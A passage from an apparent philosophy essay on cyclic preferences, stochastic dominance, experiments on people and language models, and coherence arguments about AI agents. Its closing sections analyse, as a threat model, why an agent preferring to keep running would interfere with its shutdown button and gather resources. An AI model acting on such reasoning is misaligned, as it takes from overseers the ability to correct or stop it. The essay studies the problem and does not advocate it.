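SSB theory avoids this result because it treats all draws with the same chances as equally good. But the restricted principle still causes a problem for the theory. The collector prefers A to B, so the principle requires her to prefer a small chance of A to the same small chance of B. When the chance is small enough, SSB theory compares these two lotteries almost entirely by how strongly she prefers each stamp to nothing. So her preference for A over nothing must be at least as strong as her preference for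 B over nothing. By the same reasoning, her preference for B over nothing must be at least as strong as for C, and for C at least as strong as for A, so all three are equally strong.

That might be tolerable for stamps, but it extends to money. Since A is as good as $30 and C is as good as $20, the restricted principle also requires $30 and $20 to have the same score against nothing. She must then prefer a 1.1% chance of $20 to a 1% chance of $30, because the slightly higher chance of winning outweighs the larger prize. No sensible person would want her preferences among stamps to commit her to this.

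SSB theory suggests a better restriction than ruling out cycles among the outcomes. A replacement may count as an improvement only if she prefers the new outcome to the old one and it scores at least as well as the old one against every outcome there is. A larger sum of money can pass this test, but stamp A fails it as a replacement for B because A does worse than B against C.

Improvements of this kind can't form a cycle, because "scores at least as well against everything" is transitive. The matching version is therefore consistent when she applies it to them. Small chances of the stamps no longer stop it from applying, so she prefers the 60% chance of $100 to the 50% chance in any background. Tarsney's reasoning about wealth also holds, and the arguments about careers and lives hold if an extra dollar passes a similar test for unranked outcomes. The new restriction requires less than the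 old one for prizes like A, B and nothing, but what the old one required for those prizes caused the problem.

This restriction follows from the reason for using dominance on lotteries, so it isn't just an ad hoc way for the collector to keep her cycle, at least if she already judges lotteries by their chances. The reason was that a better prize improves a lottery whatever one compares it with, which is false of a prize within a cycle. A collector who compares acts state by state can't adopt the restriction, since she rejects comparisons between prizes on different tickets. She keeps statewise dominance everywhere, but has no equally natural way to limit her rejection of the relabelling principle.

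### Trouble with unbounded values

People with transitive preferences may have to restrict the principle too. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane pointed out in 2009 that a conflict arises when there is no limit to how good outcomes can be.

Suppose someone values every dollar equally, however rich she becomes. A coin-tossing game pays $2 if the first head comes on toss 1, $4 if on toss 2, $8 if on toss 3, and so on. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. She holds two standard tickets, each of which pays the prize from the same play of this game. She can exchange them for two others whose prizes also depend on an extra coin.

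| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Each standard ticket | the game's prize | the game's prize |
| Left ticket | $2 | twice the game's prize |
| Right ticket | twice the game's prize | $2 |

The left ticket pays $2 half the time and double the game's prize the other half, so it pays $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The right ticket and a standard ticket have exactly the same chances. By the relabelling principle, exchanging a standard ticket for the left or right ticket makes no difference.

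But if she makes both exchanges, she gains $2 whatever happens. Her two standard tickets together pay twice the game's prize, and the left and right tickets together pay $2 more. Statewise dominance implies that she is better off.

The two halves of stochastic dominance conflict here only under the further assumption that if she is indifferent to an exchange on its own, she remains indifferent to it when she holds another ticket. This assumption is natural for someone who values every dollar equally. If she accepts it, along with transitivity for ties, she has to reject one of the halves, even though her preferences among sums of money are as orderly as possible. Without the assumption, stochastic dominance for money is consistent even when the prizes have no upper limit.

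The example needs a game whose average prize is infinite. If the average were finite, the new tickets would have the same total average as the old ones and couldn't pay $2 more every time. Adding $2 to an infinite average doesn't change it.

Tarsney and colleagues give a related example about populations, in which Personal Good conflicts with dominance over total welfare. The table shows the first three states of one lottery. The number of people who might exist roughly doubles from one state to the next, and the probabilities continue in the same ratio.

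| State | Probability | People with welfare 1 | People with welfare −1 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 2/9 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Third | 4/27 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Each person has a welfare of −1 in the first state in which she exists and 1 in every later state, so if she exists at all, she has a 2/3 chance of a good life. A second lottery reverses every sign, which lowers that chance to 1/3 but makes the total welfare always 1. The first lottery gives everyone better prospects but is certain to produce less total welfare.

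A defender of cyclic preferences can fairly point out that her critics also have to limit principles they find obvious, but she is still in a harder position than they are. They can avoid the conflict over money by denying that each further dollar is worth as much as the last. Both examples also need infinitely many possible outcomes, while the collector's case needs only three stamps and three tickets.

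## What people and language models do when tested

Experiments test theories about how people or machines actually choose, but they cannot show whether cyclic preferences are rational. Even if most people violated stochastic dominance, the principle could be correct, just as a common mistake in arithmetic doesn't change the right answer. Experiments still matter because some defenders of cycles, such as Quinn, make claims about actual people.

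### People who choose a dominated lottery

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum designed this pair of lotteries to test whether people respect stochastic dominance.

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| Better | $96 (90%), $14 (5%), $12 (5%) |
| Worse | $96 (85%), $90 (5%), $12 (10%) |

*Risky decision making* (Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues, 2016) reports that about 70% of undergraduates in earlier experiments chose the worse lottery, as did about 60% of people with college degrees and about half of those with doctorates. The next table describes the same two lotteries but divides the chances the same way for both.

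| | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| Worse lottery | $96 | $90 | $12 | $12 |

Only about 10% of people chose the worse lottery when they saw it in this form. The second table does the pairing that the matching version of stochastic dominance requires, so people only have to read down the columns. Most of them seem to accept the principle but don't notice that it applies to the first table.

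Birnbaum explains the result by proposing that people give a prize more weight when it is split into two separately listed prizes. In the first table, the worse lottery lists two high prizes and one low prize, while the better one lists one high prize and two low prizes. Cumulative prospect theory can't explain the result because it always satisfies dominance.

In the 2016 experiment, 100 people worked through repeated blocks of 40 choices, which included this pair and a similar one. In the first block, women chose the dominated lottery 68% of the time and men 59%. By their last block, the rates had fallen to 50% and 43%. Practice evidently helped, but many people still chose the worse lottery after seeing the same problems repeatedly.

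### How random errors imitate a cycle

Cycles are harder to detect than dominance violations, because they involve at least three choices and people sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. She appears to have a cycle if she gets only the last choice wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% of the time. She appears to have the opposite cycle if she gets only the first two wrong, which happens 0.9% of the time. In total, she shows a cycle 9% of the time, even though her preferences are transitive.

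Asking every question twice helps to tell her apart from someone with a real cycle.

| Chooser | Shows a cycle in one round | Shows the same cycle in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive, 10% errors | 9% | 0.7% |
| Cyclic, 10% errors | 73% | 53% |
| Tosses a coin for every choice | 25% | 3% |

Birnbaum's true-and-error models build on this idea. They assume a person has the same true preferences throughout a short session, so any change in her answers is due to error. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, gives an example in which 100 people choose twice between A and B. Of these, 65 choose A both times, 15 choose B both times and 20 switch. If everyone makes errors at the same rate e, the chance of switching is 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 20% gives an error rate of about 11%. People choose B 25% of the time, but after correcting for errors, the model estimates that only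 about 18% truly prefer it.

For three options, researchers use the model to estimate how many people have each of the eight possible preference patterns, two of which are cycles. They then check whether the model fits much worse when they assume that nobody has a cyclic pattern. A "true" preference here is only a systematic one. As Birnbaum points out, someone who systematically chooses a dominated gamble might stop if another person showed her the mistake.

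Response times can also help distinguish intransitive preferences from error. People usually take longer and make more errors when choosing between options they like about equally, so a cycle of three quick choices is harder to attribute to error than one that includes a long hesitation. But a quick answer can also come from carelessness or a rule of thumb, so speed alone doesn't prove a preference.

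Combining different people's answers can also produce a cycle that none of them has individually, as in the voting paradox. Birnbaum and colleagues similarly argue that the data in Amos Tversky's well-known 1969 study could have come from a mixture of transitive preferences. Later attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed.

The 2016 experiment shows how much repetition matters. It included a third lottery, with a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12, which is better than one of the other two lotteries and worse than the other. Birnbaum and his co-authors had suspected that people would notice dominance in the two comparisons with this middle lottery but miss it when comparing the other two, which would produce a cycle. In the first block, 13 of the 100 participants showed this cycle with the original prizes and 17 with the similar set, but only three showed it with both. In the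 last block, only one person did.

The most common pattern among people in the first block was to rank the worse lottery first, the better one second and the middle one last. This ranking violates dominance but is transitive.

### Gambles designed to produce cycles

David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna published a test more favourable to cycles in 2018. They offered 100 participants choices within 11 sets of three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes. In one set, gamble X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. Anyone who follows the most-probable-winner rule will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

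Butler and Pogrebna found cycles, but more of them ran in the opposite direction. Birnbaum puts the rate of intransitive behaviour in their data at 18% on average, and at 44% in the four sets with the most cycles. The second figure is inflated because choosing the sets with the highest rates also favours those where chance produced the most cycles. When Birnbaum reanalysed the data in 2020 with a true-and-error model, he found small but statistically significant violations of transitivity in only four of the 11 sets.

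Birnbaum then gave those four sets to 22 people, who answered each question 60 times. One person's cycles fitted the most-probable-winner rule, and six others were intransitive in at least one set some of the time. The experiment also included dominance tests, which five participants failed more than half the time. Two of the five chose the dominated gamble all 60 times, although their answers to 720 other questions were almost perfectly consistent and transitive.

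The 2023 study tested both principles on a larger group of 220 students. The prize depended on the colour of a marble drawn from an urn of red, white and blue marbles, and the same draw applied to both gambles in a choice. The table lists each gamble's prizes for the three colours and the model's estimate of the share of people who truly preferred the dominated gamble. The 89 cautious participants are those who usually chose the safer gamble in the other questions.

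| Dominating gamble | Dominated gamble | All 220 | 89 cautious | 131 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $9, $8 | $8, $8, $8 | 18% | 45% | 3% |
| $12, $12, $8 | $10, $10, $7 | 12% | 28% | 3% |
| $8, $8, $8 | $4, $4, $2 | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| $8, $8, $8 | $5, $5, $2 | 4% | 6% | 2% |

Nearly half of the cautious participants preferred a certain $8 to a gamble that could not pay less than $8. Birnbaum suspects that the experiment encouraged this, because almost every other question was a choice between a safer gamble and a riskier one. Cautious people may have learned to look for the safe gamble without comparing the prizes. If so, they were using a shortcut rather than rejecting statewise dominance.

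The same students showed very few real cycles. Each faced four sets of three gambles in two sessions, which gave 1,760 opportunities for a cycle. A cycle appeared in 155 of these (8.8%) on the first round of questions, about what a transitive person with a 10% error rate would produce. The same cycle appeared again on the second round in 41 cases (2.3%), which is more than errors alone would explain. The model's estimate is that about 3% of true preference patterns were cyclic. Birnbaum considers this effect too small to build a general theory of choice on.

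It is unclear why the rate was so much lower than in the two earlier studies. The shared urn should have made cycles more likely, since people can easily see which gamble wins on more colours. Birnbaum mentions that several people in the 60-round study developed cycles only after many sessions, but Butler and Pogrebna's experiment was about as short as his and had the highest rate of the three.

Birnbaum finds it ironic that a person who counts winning colours will always choose a dominating gamble but will also have cyclic preferences in these sets. The cycles in these experiments, like those of the gambler with the three dice, are among gambles for money. The argument from stochastic dominance therefore applies to them only if the gambles themselves count as prizes.

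### Cycles in the choices of language models

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so it may give different answers to the same question. Its answers also depend on the wording and on which option comes first. Researchers who attribute preferences to a model are describing a pattern in its choices and need not assume that it wants anything.

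The best-known study is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They asked 23 models which of two outcomes each would prefer, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about only a selection of the 124,750 possible pairs, presented each pair in both orders, and pooled the answers. They then drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply as the models became larger, to below 1% for the largest.

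This rate is low, since coin tosses would produce cycles 25% of the time. But three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list will often differ greatly in appeal, which makes a cycle unlikely. By contrast, Butler and Pogrebna chose their gambles to make cycles likely, and Quinn made neighbouring settings of the dial impossible to tell apart. Pooling the two orders also makes a model that always picks the first option appear indifferent between the two. A count of strict cycles leaves out any weak cycles that such ties create, although weak cycles also lead to a contradiction under the matching version.

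The effect of order can be very large. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (how widely the results vary). The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the models gave one of the two labels more than 95% of the probability on average.

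To correct for this, Buchanan and Foster presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Their transitivity test used 1,080 prompts for each of the seven models whose internal scores they could read. It covered only sets in which the model's first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and checked whether the model also chose A over C. Four of the twelve models always passed, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Seven passed between 95.7% and 99.4% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 85.7% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from *Utility Engineering*, because a model choosing at random would fail half of these tests but only a quarter of the ones in that paper.

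### One noisy ranking or several rankings

Both studies suggest that cycles are rare, but neither settles whether the cycles that do occur are random errors. Chawla, Thompson and Young examined this question in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), using seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models judged which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more inhabitants and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels, for a total of at least 9,800 queries per model and task.

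They tested strong stochastic transitivity, which is stricter than the absence of cycles, and did not report the share of cycles. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 55% would violate the condition without creating a cycle. The condition holds for any model that gives each item a fixed score, adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score and picks the item with the higher total.

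Every model violated the condition by more than this kind of noise could explain, and the violations remained when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately. The average shortfall beyond what noise would produce was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Some violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

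Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model has several transitive rankings and may use a different one for each answer. Suppose a model uses the ranking A, B, C half the time and B, C, A the other half. It will always choose B over C, but its other two choices depend on which ranking it uses. If someone asks once about each pair, there is a one-in-four chance that the model will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If it also has the ranking C, A, B and uses all three equally often, it will make each of these choices two-thirds of the time, so the cycle can persist even when each question is asked repeatedly.

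True-and-error models are of little help here because they assume a chooser has the same true preferences throughout a session, whereas a language model that handles each query separately may use a different ranking every time. Chawla and colleagues instead tested their idea by predicting a model's choices on pairs they had left out of the analysis. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted these choices at least as well as a single noisy ranking did, and its advantage was largest on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

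The factual tasks show that a mixture of rankings need not reflect different values. City populations can't form a cycle, so any inconsistency about them must come from mistakes. In the analysis of DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers, Denver, the 19th largest US city, came third in two rankings and 41st in a more common one. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

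If the mixture explanation is right, these models differ from the stamp collector, who has all three of her preferences at once. The argument from stochastic dominance uses all three in a single choice between two draws, so a model that uses one transitive ranking throughout that choice would not face the contradiction, even if its answers to separate questions form a cycle.

### Models that judge other models' answers

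Developers often use a language model to decide which of two answers to an instruction is better. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older OpenAI models in this role, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges compared pairs of answers that sets of three models gave to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a widely used test. Each judge compared every pair four times, twice in each order.

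GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive for 4.0% to 8.5% of the instructions, depending on which three models it was judging. The rate was highest when the three were about equally good. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% for every set of three, which is close to what coin tosses would give. Xu and colleagues suggest that this judge could not tell which answers were better, so its biases determined most of its verdicts. They also averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions and found no cycle among the 20 models they compared.

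The stronger judge was also less intransitive in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), which compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Letting the judges reason step by step before comparing two answers made their verdicts more accurate but also more intransitive. Changing the judge's instructions seems to help little. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier attempts with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

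These verdicts are a kind of measurement, and a judge whose verdicts are intransitive may just be measuring badly. Having the judge score each answer separately and then comparing the average scores avoids cycles, because numerical order is transitive. But this guarantees transitivity even if the scores are inaccurate.

### Dominance tests on language models

Buchanan and Foster also tested their twelve models on pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation. Every model gave that portfolio the higher probability every time. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the models respect stochastic dominance, because a portfolio can be better on both measures without stochastically dominating the other. For example, $5 for certain has a higher average and a lower standard deviation than an even chance of $8 or nothing, but it doesn't stochastically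 dominate the gamble, because the gamble is more likely to pay at least $6.

The test also leaves out the cases that people found hardest. In Birnbaum's first dominance test, the better gamble paid $10, $9 or $8 and the worse one always paid $8, so the better gamble had the higher standard deviation. A model that always chose the safe option would fail that test but could pass Buchanan and Foster's. Their standard is also lenient because a model passes if it gives the better portfolio a probability of 51%.

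*Utility Engineering* offers indirect evidence on whether language models respect stochastic dominance. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how highly each model valued lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared this with the average value of the prizes. The gap was smaller in larger models. An agent whose valuations matched the averages exactly would respect stochastic dominance, but a gap that is only small on average still allows violations when two lotteries are close in value.

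None of these studies tests dominance over outcomes that the same model ranks in a cycle. The experiments on people don't either, because their prizes were sums of money. To run such a test, a researcher would first have to find three outcomes that a chooser ranks in a cycle over many repetitions, in several wordings and with each pair presented in both orders. She could then offer the chooser the Easy Lottery, with these outcomes on the three tickets and a small fee for the shift.

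The researcher should describe the draws in more than one way. A table with one column per ticket clearly shows that the shift improves every ticket, while a list of prizes and chances clearly shows that nothing has changed. Birnbaum's students changed their choices when he divided the same chances differently, so a chooser might pay the fee after seeing the table and refuse it after seeing the list. That would be evidence that the description affects the choice, but it would not show which of the two principles the chooser rejects.

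## What the argument adds to claims about AI agents

Some writers on AI safety predict the preferences of future AI agents without testing any system. They expect a capable agent to avoid trades that are sure to leave it worse off, and they infer that its preferences must be transitive. The argument from stochastic dominance might support the same prediction without appealing to trades, but only if capable agents accept both statewise dominance and the relabelling principle.

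### From sure losses to expected utility

Steve Omohundro put forward this line of reasoning, now known as the coherence argument, in papers from 2007 and 2008. Carlsmith associates it most closely with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument has three steps.

1. If an agent's preferences violate certain axioms, some series of trades or bets will leave it worse off for certain, and it will accept them.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not accept such a series.
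3. So a sufficiently capable agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, and it acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

People who use the argument often add that such an agent will try to gain resources and resist being shut down.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries fit expected utility theory exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms.

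| Axiom | What it requires | Argument from a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent ranks every pair of lotteries. | A series of trades that the agent may accept but can also refuse |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | The money pump |
| Independence | If A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with C in the same proportions. | A more complicated money pump |
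| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and another is worse. | A fixed payment to avoid a tiny risk, which is not a sure loss |

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) objects that no theorem establishes the first step of the coherence argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses. The complete class theorem comes closer. It implies that a policy maximises expected utility, for some assignment of probabilities, if no other policy does better in some circumstances without doing worse in others. But it assumes that the agent already has complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent needs them.

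Omohundro claimed that his version of the expected utility theorem was "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". According to EJT, he overlooked completeness and so mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity. Without a general theorem, the case for each axiom depends on its own series of trades and on assumptions about how the agent responds to them.

### A money pump and the replies to it

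Suppose the stamp collector owns stamp A and $100. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay up to $5 to exchange any stamp for one she prefers. A trader charges $1 for each exchange.

| | Stamp | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | $100 |
| After exchanging A for C | C | $99 |
| After exchanging C for B | B | $98 |
| After exchanging B for A | A | $97 |

After 33 rounds, she would have stamp A and $1.

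She can avoid this by planning ahead. Suppose she knows that the trader will make only these three offers and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She would accept the third offer, so if she accepts the second, she will end up with A and $97. If she refuses the second, she will keep C and $99, which she prefers. She therefore expects to refuse the second offer, so the first is a choice between A with $100 and C with $99. She pays $1, which she thinks is a fair price, to exchange A for the stamp she prefers, and then stops trading.

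In 2020, Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works on agents who reason backwards in this way. The collector again starts with A.

| Stage | Her options | What she does if she looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay $1 to keep A and stop, or go on | Pays, because going on would leave her with B |
| 2 | Exchange A for B and stop, or go on | Takes B, because going on would leave her with C |
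| 3 | Exchange A for C, or keep A | Takes C |

She pays a dollar for a stamp she already owns, though she could have kept it for free by going on twice and then refusing C.

A defender of cyclic preferences can answer that someone with such preferences should choose a plan and stick to it. In a dialogue in Carlsmith's essay, an imagined agent with cyclic preferences picks the option it would take if all of them were available at once, then follows a plan that leads to that option. Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Arif Ahmed for a full defence of this strategy. If the collector plans to end up with A, she goes on at the first two stages, refuses C at the third and pays nothing.

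This means turning down C, although she prefers it to A. Gustafsson's main objection, as Carlsmith summarises it, is that keeping a commitment against one's later preferences is irrational. Carlsmith disagrees, and mentions a case of Derek Parfit's in a related context. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert, and a driver will rescue him only if she can tell that he will pay her once they reach town. By then he will no longer need her. A hitchhiker who never acts against his later preferences will refuse to pay in town, so the driver will leave him in the desert.

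Plans are less useful when the offers are unexpected. Carlsmith's imagined agent accepts that it may sometimes pay money to end up where it started, but doesn't think this is always a mistake. The agent cites Johann Frick's case of a woman who prefers having a moderately happy child to having none, and having none to having a very happy child who needs an expensive operation. But if she had a child who could benefit from the operation, she would be obliged to pay for it.

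She pays to conceive, believing that no operation exists. She then learns that one exists and pays to reserve it, because she thinks it is too late to call off the pregnancy. Finally, she learns that she is not pregnant yet and pays to avoid becoming pregnant. She has paid three times and is still childless, yet it is hard to say which payment was irrational. One can reply that having a child whose operation she has wrongly refused is a different outcome from having a child who could not have had one. But Baumann objected to this kind of redescription.

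### A pump for preferences without a strict cycle

The standard money pump relies on strict preferences, so it doesn't work on someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but prefers A to C. She would have no reason to pay to swap one stamp for another she likes equally. In 2010, Gustafsson proposed using dominance to turn such preferences into a strict cycle. The three draws below show how this can work.

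| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | A | B | C |
| Second draw | B | C | A |
| Third draw | C | A | B |

If she exchanges the first draw for the second, she gets A instead of C on ticket 3 and a stamp she likes just as much on each of the other tickets. Exchanging the second for the third gives her the same improvement on ticket 2, and exchanging the third for the first gives it to her on ticket 1. If she follows statewise dominance, she will pay a little for each exchange and end with the draw she started with.

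This pump uses the same shift as the argument from stochastic dominance. It has no effect on an agent who judges lotteries by their probabilities alone, because all three draws give the same chances of the same stamps. For preferences without a strict cycle, then, the pump does not independently support transitivity, because it works only on an agent who already accepts statewise dominance, one of the two principles at issue.

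Agents with unranked outcomes can also lose from a series of trades. In 1997, Ruth Chang described an agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version, A-minus, but ranks neither against B. It might trade A for B and then B for A-minus. EJT points out that the agent's preferences don't force it to make these trades, and proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has traded A for B refuses A-minus and keeps B. If the agent foresees the trades and its strict preferences are transitive, the policy never requires it to act against a preference.

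The same policy would have a greater drawback for the collector. Once she has exchanged A for C, it tells her to refuse B, because she has turned down A and prefers A to B. But she also prefers B to C, so the policy protects her money only by making her act against one of the preferences in her cycle.

### One choice instead of a series of trades

Plans make no difference in the Easy Lottery, because the collector decides only once whether to pay a dollar to move the three stamps to different tickets. The table compares the Easy Lottery with the money pump.

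| | Money pump | Easy Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Number of choices | Several | One |
| Other party | A trader who knows the agent's preferences | Anyone who runs a fair draw |
| Can the agent avoid the problem by planning? | Often | No |
| What the agent must accept for the argument to work | That losing money for nothing is bad | Statewise dominance and the relabelling principle |

The dominance argument has a weakness as a prediction about AI. Almost any agent that can use money has some reason to avoid wasting it, but an agent need not follow a principle just because philosophers find it obvious. Violating such a principle doesn't stop a machine from working, since a machine whose preferences form a cycle will still either pay or not pay.

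If an agent has stable, cyclic preferences among the stamps, and its choice follows a settled preference between the draws, it violates statewise dominance if it refuses to pay and the relabelling principle if it pays. This doesn't show that capable agents won't have cyclic preferences, unless there is also reason to think that they will follow both principles.

### What agents ought to be like and what they will be like

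Carlsmith separates the question of whether an agent ought to have coherent preferences from whether powerful AI systems will have them. Someone could expect a future full of expected utility maximisers and still see no reason to become one. Carlsmith suggests that a system might become more coherent by modifying itself or through outside forces such as training or commercial pressure. The essay is mainly about self-modification, but Carlsmith guesses that the outside forces provide stronger evidence that powerful AI systems will have coherent preferences.

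The case for self-modification is that coherence would save the agent money without requiring any sacrifice. Carlsmith replies that coherence does require a sacrifice. If the collector decides always to keep A, she overrides her preference for C over A. If she settles on C, she overrides her preference for B over C, and if she settles on B, she overrides her preference for A over B. Each of the coherent agents she could become would like the extra dollar, but the dollar gives her no reason to become one rather than another.

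A similar problem arises if an AI agent with this cycle builds a successor with transitive preferences, ranking A above B and B above C. The successor will then prefer A to C and will pay to exchange C for A, even though its creator prefers C to A. The creator might do better to build a successor that keeps the cycle but sticks to its plans.

Rohin Shah and Katja Grace disagree about outside pressure. Shah has argued that coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Grace (2021) argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. As the title indicates, Grace defends a force toward such behavior, which is weaker than a guarantee of it.

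Adam Bales doubts that the pressure to avoid sure losses will be enough for us to predict AI behaviour. In a summary of Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Riley Harris lists three claims that would allow such predictions from the coherence argument, all of which Bales rejects: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what expected utility maximisers do.

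To exploit a cycle in an agent's preferences, someone must know about it, want to profit from it and be able to offer the right goods. Anyone that determined could also use lies or threats, which work on coherent agents too. Removing every cycle also takes effort and computation that developers could use to improve other abilities. Company boards are under strong commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Coherence may still be worth the effort and computation in situations that an agent meets often, but this would make the agent coherent only in those situations.

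### Pressure against each half of the principle

Selection pressure against violating the relabelling principle is easy to find. An agent that buys three shifts in a row ends up with the tickets it started with and is visibly $3 poorer. Even a single purchase leaves its chances unchanged.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) describes how training might correct a similar fault. In one example, a barista is equally likely to hand a coffee-fetching agent either of two identical cups, and the agent offers a bribe to make one of them more likely. The user cares about the money but not about which cup arrives, so training will discourage the bribe.

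Refusing to pay in the Easy Lottery leaves no such trace. The agent keeps its dollar and gets a stamp, and no trader profits at its expense. A developer could notice the problem only by knowing that, whichever ticket came up, the agent would have preferred the stamp from the other draw. Training may discourage the related habit of paying to avoid free information, but an agent without that habit can still violate statewise dominance.

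The kind of feedback also matters. If training gives the agent a numerical reward for each stamp, the rewards rank the stamps. Suppose A earns 3 points, B earns 2 and C earns 1. The average is 2 points with or without the shift, so the agent gains nothing by paying for it. Here training discourages the cycle as well as the payment.

If a judge who shares the collector's cyclic preferences compares the results of an agent that pays with those of an agent that doesn't, the judge's feedback could favor either agent.

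| How the two agents draw | Paying agent wins | Paying agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Both results depend on the same ticket | 3 out of 3 | 0 out of 3 |
| Each agent draws its own ticket | 3 out of 9 | 6 out of 9 |

With a shared ticket, the paying agent always has the stamp that the judge prefers. With separate tickets, each of its stamps beats only one of the three the other agent might have, and when both have the same stamp, the paying agent loses because it has a dollar less. Shared tickets train agents to compare acts state by state, while separate tickets train them to compare probabilities. Ordinary training rarely repeats the same chance events for two different choices, so if a capable agent does have cyclic preferences, it seems more likely to refuse to pay, though no experiment has tested this.

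### What one can still predict about a cyclic agent

If capable agents don't satisfy stochastic dominance, the coherence argument loses possible support for two of its four axioms, transitivity and independence. The single-choice argument for transitivity fails, and if the agent also rejects statewise dominance, so does the money pump for preferences without a strict cycle. The derivation of independence fails too, because it requires the agent to apply the matching version of stochastic dominance to lotteries as well as to final outcomes. The other two axioms, completeness and continuity, don't depend on stochastic dominance.

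Without transitivity, no set of utilities can represent the agent's preferences, so its choices are harder to predict. For ten outcomes, an expected utility maximiser's preferences among lotteries depend on eight numbers, because one can set the utilities of the best and worst outcomes at 1 and 0. In SSB theory, they depend on 44, because each of the 45 pairs of outcomes has its own score and only the overall scale is arbitrary. An observer who has seen the agent choose A over B and B over C also can't infer how it will choose between A and C.

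Some of the predictions that worry people still hold, however. Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to do better if it keeps running will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the theorem's six assumptions, which include transitivity and a condition called monotonicity. Monotonicity implies that if two mixtures combine the same two lotteries, the agent finds the mixture with the higher probability of the preferred lottery at least as good as the other.

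The simplest case doesn't need transitivity. Suppose the agent prefers a future in which it keeps running, U, to one in which it is shut down, P. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it. If it interferes, the chance falls to 10%. Under SSB theory, interfering scores

(0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5) × φ(U, P) = 0.4 × φ(U, P).

The score is positive whenever the agent prefers U, whatever cycles its preferences form among other outcomes. Comparing acts state by state gives the same result however the two options are connected, because the chances for and against U always differ by 40 percentage points. Both theories satisfy monotonicity when there are only two outcomes, since a cycle needs at least three.

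The same goes for the prediction that capable agents will gather resources. An agent that follows SSB theory will take free money if having more money never makes an outcome compare worse with any other outcome. An agent can meet this condition and still have cyclic preferences among stamps. So evidence that an AI agent has cyclic preferences is not evidence that it is harmless.

Proof that an agent is coherent also wouldn't be enough to predict its behaviour. As Carlsmith notes, any pattern of behaviour can be interpreted as maximising some utility function. Even the collector's three trades fit expected utility theory if she attaches high utility to owning C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two. To predict her next trade, one needs to know what she cares about, which the axioms don't specify.

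### Agents that leave some outcomes unranked

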